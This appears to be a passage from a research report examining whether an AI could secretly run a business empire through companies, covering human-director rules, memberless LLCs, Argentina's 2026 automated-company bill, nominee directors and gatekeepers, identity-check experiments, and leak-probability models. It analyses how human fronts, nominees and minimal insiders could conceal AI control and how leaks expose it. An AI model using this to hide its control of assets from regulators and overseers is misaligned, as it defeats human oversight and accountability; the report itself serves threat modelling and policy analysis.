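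These measures change little for corporations, because Delaware and most other states already require directors to be human. They have more effect on limited liability companies, where any legal person can be the manager, because they prevent an AI from qualifying. But they only regulate who holds the office, so a human manager can still do whatever an AI recommends.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the human requirement should stay. Rhee thinks recognising AI managers would create economic value. He would allow them only in private, non-corporate firms, because corporations are larger and their failures do more harm to outsiders. Knobel wants at least one human involved in every company and liable for what it does, because the threat of prison does not deter an AI. He suggests this person should live in the country where the company is registered and prove their identity in person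 when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes.

Knobel's proposal would make it harder to run a company with no human. But it would not necessarily increase the number of humans in a group of companies, because the same person could be liable for all of them.

### One person for a hundred companies

A Delaware corporation with an ordinary bank account has four roles that need a human: the director, the responsible party for its tax number, the control person named to the bank and the individual who opens the account. A hundred such corporations have 400 of these roles, but one person can lawfully fill them all and own all the shares.

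| | 1 company | 10 companies | 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles that need a human, Delaware corporations | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Different humans needed, Delaware corporations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different humans needed, UK private companies | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different directors needed, Indian private companies | 2 | 2 | 10 |

The Indian figures are higher because Indian law lets one person hold no more than 20 directorships, and a hundred private companies with two directors each have 200 to fill. A country that wanted large groups to involve more people would need a similar cap, since the British and American rules require a person for each company but let the same person serve them all.

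The answer of one assumes a single human owner. If four people each owned a quarter of every company, an American bank would have to identify all four, but the total would stay at four whether they owned one company or 100. One person is still enough if an AI is secretly in charge and that person fronts for it, although they may then be unable to give the tax authority and the bank truthful answers.

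Using this minimum number of people would make the secret easier to discover. In the UK, anyone who searched the public register for the director's name would find 100 companies. In the US, the link would be less visible to the public, but the IRS would hold 100 applications naming the same responsible party, and any bank that served several of the companies would see the same control person for each. A careful reader of those files could discover the common control without help from an insider.

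A group that wanted its companies to look unrelated would therefore have a reason to involve more people than the law requires. A group of 100 companies would have ten directors if each served ten companies, and 100 if each served only one. Any nominee director would be at least a partial-knowledge insider. Nominees still couldn't stand in for the real owner on the tax form or at the bank, so each company would also need someone to make those declarations, truthfully or not.

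## Attempts to form companies with no human in them

The ordinary rules on directors and owners assume that a chain of companies eventually ends with a human. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that in the United States it doesn't have to. In 2026 Argentina's government asked its Congress to explicitly allow companies with no human in them. If either route works, a covert AI business empire could lawfully operate without a human owner, and perhaps fewer people would know about it.

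### Bayern's memberless company

Members own a limited liability company (LLC), and a contract called the operating agreement determines how it makes decisions. Unlike a corporation, it doesn't need a board. Bayern (2019) argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that this freedom lets anyone give software the practical powers of a legal person, such as making contracts, owning property and suing. The company holds these powers, and the software decides what the company does without becoming a legal person itself. The software needn't be intelligent, as long as someone can prove its output to a court.

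The argument has four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member. Everyone now accepts one-member companies, although lawyers once regarded them as a dubious loophole.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to whatever the software decides. Companies already pay people according to formulas that only software calculates, and courts enforce the results.
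3. The founder transfers the software and any equipment it needs to the company, which can own property like any other LLC.
4. The founder gives up membership, and nobody takes their place.

The dispute is mostly about the fourth step. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. That appears to rule out Bayern's company, but he points out that the 90-day limit is only a default rule, which an operating agreement can replace. The model act lists the rules that an agreement can't change, and this one isn't on the list. An official comment on the 2013 version describes every ground for dissolution as a default except dissolution by a court or by the state.

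Some other states also allow LLCs without members. Bayern notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that New York's statute lets an LLC continue without members for 180 days "or such other period" as its operating agreement provides. Virginia sets no default time limit and also allows a company to begin with no members. That provision exists for "shelf" companies, which people set up in advance and keep until somebody needs one, so the legislators probably weren't thinking of companies that had removed their owners.

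Even if a court decided that the company had dissolved, the company could still sue and sell its assets while winding up its affairs. Winding up can take years, and people who aren't members can manage it.

Bayern needs only one state's courts to agree with him, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs. A memberless company formed in that state could then do business in the others.

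For states that insist on members, Bayern also suggests keeping the members but making them powerless. In his most extreme example, the founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, and 990 of them have to agree before they can change anything. This might work legally, but it would make secrecy harder, because a thousand people would know that somebody had paid them to join a company they knew nothing about. Bayern thinks four supporters of the project would normally be enough.

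### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, agrees with Bayern about the law and finds the result alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018), whose title refers to legal entities with no human controllers, argues that software can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most types of company in most countries. This is hard to reconcile with the many laws that require a human director, unless the director only carries out the software's decisions.

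LoPucki mainly worries that a company gives a capable AI an identity under which it can trade and build up wealth while concealing that it isn't human. This is very close to the covert business empire scenario.

LoPucki expects companies with no human in them to do best in crime, where having no human in charge is the greatest advantage. An AI has no body to arrest and doesn't fear prison or death. It can also copy itself and sacrifice a copy. A money launderer might gain a lot from these traits, while an honest bicycle-rental firm would gain little. Another of his examples is an anonymous company that matches hired killers with customers.

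The advantage is limited, because the company in the example still needs killers, and the police can arrest and question them. LoPucki also describes autonomous online businesses as hiring people for their offline work. An AI that can't be punished would therefore still depend on people who could be punished and could give evidence about whatever they knew.

LoPucki thinks governments would struggle to stop such companies because governments compete to register companies. American states earn money from registrations, and a company can choose where to register and move to another state later. Since companies generally prefer less regulation, he expects this competition to end in "no meaningful regulation at all". A state that banned control by software would lose business to a state that allowed it, and the companies could keep trading across the border. Most states also don't know who controls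 the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones to ban.

Events since 2018 only partly support him. The US has loosened its disclosure rules, but Britain, which also competes for registrations, has tightened its identity checks. Idaho's and Utah's laws against AI personhood would probably not stop Bayern's scheme, because the legal person in it is the company, not the software.

### Scherer's objections and Bayern's answer

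The lawyer Matthew Scherer challenged Bayern's reading of the statutes in blog posts and then in a 2019 article in the *Nevada Law Journal*. According to Bayern, Scherer's main argument is about definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also notes that the statutes were written for companies run by members or managers, and that New York's refers to a manager as "him or her", which suggests to him that the legislators meant a human being. His broader objection is that courts would find a company run by software absurd and refuse to recognise it.

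Other scholars have raised related doubts. Robert Hillman similarly argued that a partnership must dissolve when only one partner is left, because the law defines a partnership as an association of two or more people. Lauren Scholz has suggested that an agreement to do whatever an algorithm decides may be too vague for a court to enforce. If she is right, Bayern's scheme fails at the second step, although she wasn't writing about it.

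Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law explicitly provides for a period without members. He argues that if the definition allows a company to have no members for 180 days, it can hardly determine how much longer that may last. He adds that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, despite the words "him or her". His answer to Scholz's concern is that courts already enforce much vaguer agreements.

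Bayern answers the charge of absurdity with a story about a robot that buys a house. The robot's company pays $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who the owner is and go to court. Bayern asks what the judge could sensibly do. Nobody has cheated the neighbours, and it would be odd to give the seller both the house and the money. By the time anyone challenged a real company of this kind, it might have completed millions of transactions that would be just as hard to undo.

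Bayern has the better argument about the text, at least as he presents the dispute. His story about the house is a less convincing guide to what courts would do, because the robot in it has done nothing wrong. A judge might be much less patient with a company that had misled its bank about who controlled it. A court or the state can still dissolve the company, whatever its operating agreement says. Bayern accepts that legislators could repeal the provisions he relies on, but he would rather they dealt with actual abuses, as they do when people misuse ordinary LLCs.

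No court appears to have ruled on a company with no human in it. When Bayern answered Scherer in 2019, he had no such ruling to cite and discussed a legal challenge only as a hypothetical.

### Company forms for blockchain organisations

Some legislators have begun to give software a formal place in company law. They have focused mostly on decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO uses programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. These programs contain the DAO's rules and carry out its decisions automatically.

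In 2018, Vermont created a type of LLC that can use blockchain technology for its governance "in whole or in part". Bayern treats the words "in whole" as a sign that the law is moving toward his view. Those words do suggest that software could make all of a company's decisions, but a rule about how a company governs itself doesn't establish that it can exist without members.

### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

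On 29 May 2026 Argentine President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to overhaul the country's 1972 company law. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a note by the law firm Marval, the bill would create a special type of company for DAOs. It would also let companies operate through AI agents without any employees if they included the word "Automated" in their names.

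The government presented this as a new category, the non-human corporation. AI agents or robots would run it, and it could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the *Financial Times* on 8 June. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports his warning that legal status would give AI agents an all-purpose key to the financial, economic and political systems. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister behind the bill, defended it in the Senate later that month. Ybarra (2026), in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, quotes him as seeing no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others.

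Argentina's draft plan for AI-run companies involved more people than the announcement suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reports lawyers' analyses that the most autonomous form, the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter to set the company up, with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a compliance officer where rules against money laundering applied. The promoter would take on a great deal of risk for a company run by someone or something else, and so would have good reason to investigate it.

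After a pause, a Senate committee returned to the bill on 11 August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). The Senate's own account of the hearing, Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, records sharp disagreement. Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, said the bill would turn companies into a trap and a place for dishonest dealing. His complaint was about limited liability in general, not only AI. Matías Álvarez, the head of the government's financial intelligence unit, said the bill would preserve and strengthen the system against money laundering.

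Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, told the senators that founders were leaving Argentina because Delaware's laws suited them better. He wanted Argentina to adopt similar rules to keep founders there. LoPucki described this kind of competition, in which one jurisdiction loosens its rules because another already has.

Eight days later the government backed down. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She wanted to prevent a disaster for which nobody could be held accountable. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also describes the change as a response to criticism.

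iProfesional adds that the original bill contained no such requirement, which seems to contradict the lawyers' reports of a representative and a promoter. The likeliest explanation is that those two roles belonged to the DAO, while the separate rules for automated companies didn't mention a responsible human. The article uses the two terms almost interchangeably.

Bullrich's wording also left unclear whether the responsible party had to be human. She spoke of "concrete, physical, human" control, but she also said the management body should include at least one legal person with the skills to control automated systems, and a legal person can be a company. If a company can be the responsible party, the only humans involved might be that company's directors. A single human-run firm might then take responsibility for dozens of automated ones. If the responsible company could itself be automated,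 there might be no human in either company. The final text would have to settle this, and the government was still working on it on 19 August.

The bill doesn't seem to have become law. The EFE news agency still described it as a bill on 27 September, in a report that ABC Color published as *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). Experts whom EFE consulted described the plan as a "laboratory of artificial impunity". At the end of November Milei called Congress into a special session for December, in which it may debate only the subjects he chooses. The company bill is not among the 11 subjects listed in Diario Panorama's *El Gobierno convocó al Congreso a sesiones extraordinarias durante todo diciembre*, so Congress can't take it up before 2027 unless he adds it.

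### What these forms would change

Bayern's LLC has no owner or director, but a company needs people in other roles too. The table compares the LLC with an ordinary Delaware corporation that has a tax number and a bank account.

| Role | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Bayern's memberless LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | A person or an existing company | A person, who then leaves |
| Human owner | At least one, directly or through other companies | None |
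| Director | At least one | None |
| Responsible party for the tax number | One | One |
| Control person named to the bank | One | One |
| Person who opens the bank account | One | One |

One person can hold all the roles in the middle column, so removing two of those roles still leaves a minimum of one human.

Naming a responsible party and a control person truthfully is also harder, because both need real authority over the company and Bayern's scheme is designed so that nobody has it. The founder can't solve this by applying for the tax number before leaving, because the company would soon have to report a replacement.

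Some businesses might not need a bank. Bayern mentions a service that arranges online storage in exchange for cryptocurrency, which software might run for years without a human signature. It is much harder to imagine a drug company or a battery factory operating this way, since it has to pay wages, rent and taxes.

Customers and suppliers are less of an obstacle. Bayern notes that someone who sells a house to an LLC has no right to see its operating agreement first. But a lender or landlord can ask for a personal guarantee. The company would also need a lawyer for any lawsuit, and Bayern suggests keeping one on retainer from the start. That lawyer would probably want to know whose instructions to follow, and could learn at least that the company had no human owner.

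Argentina's plan would be even less useful to an empire that wanted to stay hidden, because the word "Automated" in a company's name would show every customer, bank and journalist that an AI may be making its decisions. If Álvarez is right that the bill leaves the money-laundering rules intact, banks would still have to look for a human behind the company. An ordinary company with one cooperative human director would attract less attention and require no change in the law.

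Bayern himself says that one cooperating human is enough to put software in charge of an ordinary one-member LLC, and he doubts that the difference between one member and none matters much in practice. He prefers none because the remaining member could rewrite the operating agreement and take the money. Removing the founder prevents that, but the founder would still know what the company was and who or what ran it, and would no longer share in its profits.

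## Nominee directors, lawyers, accountants and bankers

A group that hides its owner usually hires outsiders to sit on its boards, form its companies, check its books and hold its money. These outsiders often learn more about a company's ownership than its staff do, and in many countries they must report clients they suspect of crime.

FATF's standards ask countries to impose a duty to report suspected crime on banks, lawyers, accountants and company-service providers, which form companies for clients and supply them with addresses and directors. Hiding an owner is often legal, so a professional who knows only that a client values privacy may have nothing to report. That can change if the professional learns that the client has lied to a bank or tax authority about who controls the company.

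### Nominee directors

A nominee signs the accounts, minutes and bank forms that need a director's signature. Instructions often come through an agency, so the nominee may never learn the owner's name. According to the Miami Herald, owners of shell companies often want directors who know nothing about the business, and will accept secretaries, fast-food cooks and housewives.

In Britain a nominee has the same legal duties as any other director. Anyone whose business is acting as a director must also register with an anti-money-laundering supervisor and report suspicions. American federal law imposes no general duty on nominees to do either. Their contracts normally promise the client confidentiality, but a court can still order the nominees to testify.

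One nominee can serve hundreds or even thousands of companies. A joint investigation by the Guardian, the BBC and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) identified 28 nominees who fronted more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012). Eight people associated with one agency had held directorships at 1,830 companies in the British Virgin Islands and 3,613 in the UK, according to ICIJ's *‘Fatal Blow’ Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All*. The largest count is for a clerk at the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, whose name appeared in the registry entries of 10,967 companies, according to Panamá América's *Mossack y Fonseca another international scandal*.

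These totals overstate how many companies a nominee serves at once. The Guardian journalist James Ball explains that the newspaper's list included directorships that people had resigned from and companies that no longer existed. But the list covered only a few countries.

Nobody can follow the affairs of a thousand companies. KUNC's *The 38-Year-Old Woman Who Controls More Than 1,200 Companies* (2012) reports that a courier regularly carried batches of papers overseas to one nominee, who signed them for cash. If she had worked full-time and divided her hours equally among more than 1,200 companies, each would have got about an hour and a half a year. She would have been unlikely to notice if an AI had been making the decisions.

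At the other extreme, more than 400 people in and around the English town of Consett served as directors of more than 1,000 businesses, according to the Taipei Times (2016). They averaged only two or three companies each but don't seem to have known much more about them. One retired supermarket worker said "All we're supposed to be is just the names" and was astonished to learn that a company he directed owned pornographic websites.

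The British government tried to end the trade in nominee directors in 1999 by having a court disqualify a nominee from the island of Sark who had signed company documents thousands of times. ICIJ found that other nominees from the island had carried on from Cyprus, Dubai, Mauritius and the Caribbean.

### Lawyers and company-service providers

A lawyer who designs the whole ownership chain knows as much about it as anyone outside the group. A company-service provider may only file forms and supply an address. Many law firms do both jobs, and they often take instructions from other professionals.

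Mossack Fonseca dealt mostly with the lawyers, bankers and accountants of the people who owned its companies. When it discovered in March 2016 that somebody had copied its records, its staff frantically asked these intermediaries who the owners were. ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm’s Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients* reports that two months later the firm still couldn't identify the owners of 75% of its 10,500 active companies in Panama or more than 70% of its 28,500 in the British Virgin Islands. One Swiss adviser, who acted for 80 of the firm's companies, replied that her client had disappeared.

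The firm had more than 500 employees and collaborators in over 40 offices, according to ICIJ's *Panamanian Law Firm Is Gatekeeper To Vast Flow of Murky Offshore Secrets* (2016). It was looking after at least 44,000 active companies, including 5,379 in the Seychelles, or nearly 90 for each member of staff. Its leaked files cover more than 400 companies per member of staff, but they go back to 1977 and include many companies that had closed.

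British lawyers who form companies must report suspected money laundering to the National Crime Agency, and can be jailed for up to five years if they don't. They must not warn the client. The main exception to the reporting duty is legal professional privilege, which protects what a client tells a lawyer in order to get legal advice, but not if the client wants help with a crime. American lawyers have no general duty to report suspicious clients. Their professional rules usually allow them to reveal a client's fraud if the client used their services to commit it and it would cause serious financial harm, but rarely require them to.

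Even where professionals have a duty to report suspicious activity, their reports often come late. For its *Pandora Papers*, ICIJ examined 109 suspicious activity reports by the Panamanian law firm Alemán, Cordero, Galindo & Lee (Alcogal). In 87 of them, the firm was reporting clients whom authorities or journalists had already publicly linked to alleged wrongdoing, so at most 22 could have given the authorities their first warning.

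### Accountants

The accountants who prepare a company's books and tax returns, and the auditors who check its accounts, may never meet the owner, but they see where the money comes from and where it goes. Auditing standards require an auditor to ask about related parties, such as other companies under the same control. The managers of a company in a covert empire would have to reveal the connection or lie about it, unless they didn't know about it.

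British accountants have much the same reporting duty as lawyers, with a narrower exception for privileged advice. American accountants don't have to report suspicious clients to the Treasury. But the auditor of a publicly traded company who finds a likely illegal act must tell the company's management and board. If the act is serious and they fail to deal with it, the matter must go to the securities regulator. Contracts and professional codes require accountants to keep clients' information confidential, but accountants generally can't refuse to testify in an American federal criminal case.

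Accountants also have reputations to protect. After the leak, Mossack Fonseca suggested that a Uruguayan accountant write out and backdate a document about a company's ownership. ICIJ reports that he refused, telling the firm that a handwriting expert would easily expose it.

### Bankers

When a company opens an account, it gives the bank the names of its owners and control person, though these may not be the real ones. The bank can then see every payment through the account. If two companies in the same group use the same bank, it sees both ends of the transfers between them, which makes their common control easier to spot.

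Banks have the strictest reporting duty of the four professions. An American bank must generally report transactions of $5,000 or more within 30 days of noticing them if it suspects a crime or sees no apparent lawful purpose. It must not tell the customer, so a company's owner may not know that the authorities have been alerted. A bank's usual duty of confidentiality doesn't prevent such reports.

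Banks don't always look closely at their customers, however. In 2011 the British regulator found that over half of the banks it surveyed had failed to do the extra checks required for high-risk customers. According to *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), some explained that the customers were "very nice" or came from a respectable family. Some banks have also had business reasons to be welcoming. FinCEN's *Potential Money Laundering Risks Related to Shell Companies* describes deals in which international firms that supply nominees referred customers to American banks.

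### Field experiments on the identity checks

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman have tested these checks by posing as clients. For their first experiment, described in *Global Shell Games*, they invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 company-service providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to form a company and asked which identity documents the provider would need.

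The researchers varied the emails at random. Some came from consultants in small, rich countries with little corruption, while others contained obvious signs of corruption or terrorist financing. A provider complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo ID, and partially if it asked for weaker proof. Of the providers that replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identification.

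The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21 with more than 5,400 enquiries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compare the two rounds in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*

| Response to the enquiry | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
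| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Countries had tightened their rules considerably in the intervening decade, but the providers' behaviour hadn't improved. It may even have got slightly worse, although the second round used a different list of providers, so the small differences could mean nothing. (The published figures for the second round also add up to slightly more than 100%.)

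Caution probably doesn't explain most of the silence, because the vast majority of providers that hadn't answered in the first round also ignored a harmless follow-up from the researchers. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, found the same pattern among 1,639 firms in 176 countries.

For their experiment with banks, the researchers registered 12 real companies around the world and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms for corporate accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). They chose some countries of registration to suggest a high risk of corruption or terrorist financing. They contacted each bank three times, months apart, and received 3,532 replies to 15,563 enquiries (22.7%).

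The published breakdown combines enquiries about bank accounts with those about forming companies. Of the 18,710 enquiries, about 15% were refused and roughly 10% led to a request for identification. Findley and colleagues put the share willing to go ahead without identification at 4% in their text and 7.3% in their table. About a third of the replies that asked for identification didn't specify that it had to be the owner's.

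Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) report in *Banking bad?* that banks hardly distinguished between risky and harmless companies. Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, and most of the 116 scholars surveyed before the study expected them to. It also made no difference whether a company reported business of $500,000 or $30 million. The researchers attribute these results to large organisations following routines. The strongest warning signs did lead to more refusals, but not to closer checks on the companies that banks were willing to accept.

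These experiments measured only how banks and providers answer a first email. They didn't measure whether a bank would ask for identification before opening the account, or become suspicious once money started to move. The results still suggest that many professionals never learn who owns the companies they serve. Those professionals can't reveal the owner's name, so weak checks reduce the number of insiders with partial knowledge who could say anything useful.

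### The Panama and Pandora Papers

The Panama Papers came from a single law firm, Mossack Fonseca. In April 2016 ICIJ, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and more than 100 media partners began publishing stories based on about 11.5 million of the firm's documents. The files covered 214,488 companies, trusts and foundations in 21 jurisdictions, according to ICIJ (2016). OCCRP's *Panamanian Law Firm Is Gatekeeper To Vast Flow of Murky Offshore Secrets* puts the number of clients at 14,153. If most of these were the intermediaries that the firm called its clients, each brought in about 15 entities on average.

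The firm learned of the breach on 9 March, less than four weeks before the stories appeared. It told its clients that it had improved its security, but somebody then leaked emails in which its staff were trying to find out who the owners were. The firm closed in 2018. ICIJ's *Ten years after the Panama Papers* estimates that governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion because of the investigation. ICIJ reports that a German court convicted a former co-owner of the firm of aiding tax evasion as recently as April 2026.

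The Pandora Papers, published in 2021, contained 11.9 million files from 14 firms. Half came from two of the firms, Trident Trust and Alcogal, according to OCCRP's *What are the Pandora Papers?* ICIJ identified more than 27,000 companies and 29,000 beneficial owners from the records of 11 firms. That was more than twice as many owners as in the Panama Papers, although the earlier leak covered about eight times as many companies.

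The Panama Papers help to explain the difference. In 2017 the British Virgin Islands responded to them by requiring company-service providers to report the real owners of their companies to the authorities. The providers' files became much more revealing because they had to collect the owners' names. Many of the reports, which were meant only for the authorities, turned up in the second leak.

Changing firms didn't necessarily protect a client. ICIJ found more than 500 British Virgin Islands companies that had left Mossack Fonseca for other providers whose files then leaked as well.

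More than 600 journalists worked to make sense of the Pandora Papers files, and ICIJ spent over a year organising them. Only 4% of the files were in a structured format such as a spreadsheet, and some of the ownership forms were handwritten. ICIJ used machine learning for part of this work, and current AI models could do much more of it.

### Many companies behind one professional

Sharing professionals keeps the number of insiders low, but it means that each of them can expose more companies. Suppose that 100 companies each need a nominee, a lawyer, an accountant and a banker, and that each professional has a one in 100 chance of leaking in any year. (This number is only for illustration.)

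| Companies served by each professional | Professionals needed | Average leaks per year | Companies exposed by each leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.04 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 400 | 4 | 1 |

Leaks expose an average of four companies a year in every row, counting repeat exposures. With four professionals, that average comes from one leak every 25 years that reveals the whole group, while with 400 it comes from four leaks a year that each reveal one company with a hidden owner. The rare leak is far more damaging to an empire whose main secret is that its companies belong together, but frequent small leaks could attract investigators who then find the rest of the group.

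The table counts each professional as one person, which is too simple for a large firm. Mossack Fonseca's 500 staff and collaborators used shared computer systems, and one copy of the records was enough to expose companies in 21 jurisdictions. Even if a group had used only this firm, hundreds of people might have been able to leak its files.

How much a leak reveals also depends on whether the professional knows that the companies are connected. A nominee agency might have a group's 100 companies on its books alongside 5,000 others, with nothing to show which belong together, so its files would only give investigators a long list to work through. A lawyer who designed the group knows which companies belong to it and could expose the common control alone.

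### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Several countries have recently tightened the rules for these professions. In Singapore, for example, the Corporate Service Providers Act took effect in June 2025. People who act as nominee directors as a business must be appointed through a registered provider, which has to judge them fit for the job. Companies must also tell the registry whom each nominee represents. The public can see that a director is a nominee, but only the authorities can see who the director represents.

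In Britain, company-service providers that verify directors' identities for Companies House have had to register as authorised agents since 2025. That October, the government announced that the Financial Conduct Authority would take over anti-money-laundering supervision of lawyers, accountants and company-service providers from more than 20 bodies. Australia's reforms extend client checks and reporting duties to the same professions from July 2026. From July 2027, an EU regulation will require nominee directors to disclose who they act for.

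These rules should increase the number of professionals who know that an owner is hiding and the number who must report it. Knobel goes further in ACAMS Today, suggesting that a licensed professional confirm that a human is present when a company is formed, because such professionals have something to lose. But reports only help if the authorities can act on them. Transparency International's *Panama Papers* (2026) warns that the agencies receiving them, particularly in poorer countries, still lack resources and access to information.

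The United States has abandoned its ownership database for domestic companies. It still doesn't require most lawyers, accountants or company-service providers to report suspicious clients, so of the professionals a company uses, often only the bank has a legal duty to ask who owns the company.

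## How leak risk grows with the number of people and the years

If each insider, such as a lawyer or a nominee director, has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking in any year, four insiders have an 18% chance of at least one leak over five years, and 400 are practically certain to have one. These figures come from a short formula that needs only the number of insiders, the number of years and the leak rate, which is the chance per year that one insider discloses the secret, on purpose or by accident. The leak rate is by far the hardest to estimate. The best-known attempt, by the physicist David Robert Grimes, is based on three American scandals.

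### The basic formula

Suppose each insider has a 0.001 chance of leaking the secret each year, and so a 0.999 chance of staying silent. If insiders act independently, the chance that 20 of them all stay silent for five years is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%.

More generally, N insiders with leak rate r all stay silent for t years with a probability very close to exp(−N·r·t), where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

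chance of at least one leak = 1 − exp(−N·r·t)

For the 20 insiders, this gives a leak risk of 9.5%. The risk depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of years, so 20 people who keep a secret for five years run the same risk as five people who keep it for 20. When the risk is low, doubling either number roughly doubles the risk.

The formula also gives the largest group that keeps the risk below a chosen limit. For the risk to stay under 10%, N·r·t must be less than about 0.105.

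| Leak rate per person per year | Largest group with a risk under 10% over 5 years | Largest group with a risk under 10% over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000004 | About 5,300 | About 1,300 |
| 0.001 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2 | None |

At the highest of these rates, even one person has an 18% chance of leaking within 20 years. The answer for five years ranges from 2 to 5,300 people, so a headcount estimate is of little use without a decent estimate of the leak rate.

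Outsiders can also uncover a secret without an insider's help. If they do so at a rate of d per year, the chance of exposure becomes 1 − exp(−(N·r + d)·t). Cutting the number of insiders does not reduce this part of the risk. With an outside discovery rate of 0.02 per year (again only an illustration), an empire with no human insiders would still have a 9.5% chance of exposure within five years.

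### Grimes's version

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, describe secrets that people could really have kept. His formula for the chance of exposure is:

L = 1 − exp(−t·φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the leak rate and φ is the chance that at least one of the N conspirators leaks within a year. For groups of up to a few thousand people at the low rates Grimes uses, φ is almost equal to N·p, so the result matches the basic formula.

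The two formulas diverge for enormous groups because φ in Grimes's formula is a probability and can't exceed 1. Even a secret that everybody on Earth knew would therefore take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. For a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, Grimes gets 3.68 years, while the basic formula gives 1.8 years at the same leak rate. His follow-up paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), counts time in weeks, which cuts the minimum from three years to three weeks. A cover-up by 2.1 million telecoms workers would then probably collapse within 20 weeks, whereas the yearly version gives three years. The cap on φ makes no practical difference for a group of 20.

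### Groups that shrink or grow

Grimes models the number of conspirators over time in three ways. The number stays constant if the deception needs continual work. If the conspiracy was a single event, the number falls as the conspirators grow old and die. It can also halve at regular intervals, for instance because conspirators get rid of each other.

His original formula handled the two shrinking groups wrongly. It took the number of people left at the end and treated it as the number there had been all along. For 5,000 conspirators whose number halves every ten years, with a leak rate of five in a million, the chance of exposure seemed to peak at 12% after 14 years and then fall. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. The journalist Martin Robbins, who had checked the formula with a simulation,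 made the same objection: "You can't make a conspiracy secret again!" (Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also points out that the dead can leak, because people find their papers in attics.)

Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the faulty formula with one that adds up the risk as the group changes. With the new formula, the chance of exposure in the example is about 20% after 14 years and levels off at about 30%. The results for groups of constant size, on which Grimes had based his conclusions, didn't change. In the discussion under nmrqip's comment, the journal's handling editor argued that the mistake had only made conspiracies look safer than they were. The economist Richard Tol replied that the corrected mathematics was textbook material, so the paper's contribution could only be its data, and that three cases were too few to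 support any conclusion.

The number of people who know a business's secret is more likely to grow than shrink. The Correspondent notes that when people leave, the organisation has to tell their replacements the secret, so the group doesn't get smaller. It gets bigger, because the people who left still know. Suppose ten jobs require knowledge of the secret and two of them change hands each year. After ten years, 30 people know it, and together they have had to keep it for 200 person-years, rather than the 100 if nobody had left. At a leak rate of 0.001 per person per year, that raises the risk from 9.5% to 18%.

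### The three scandals

Grimes estimated the leak rate from three secrets that came out. In 2013, the contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for collecting internet users' data. In 1972, Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the service observed Black men with syphilis in Alabama for decades without treating them. Frederic Whitehurst revealed that the FBI's laboratory had been using unsound forensic methods, which had helped to convict innocent people.

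| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000, the NSA's whole staff | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700, the Public Health Service's modern officer corps | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500, the modern forensic staff | 6 | 245 |

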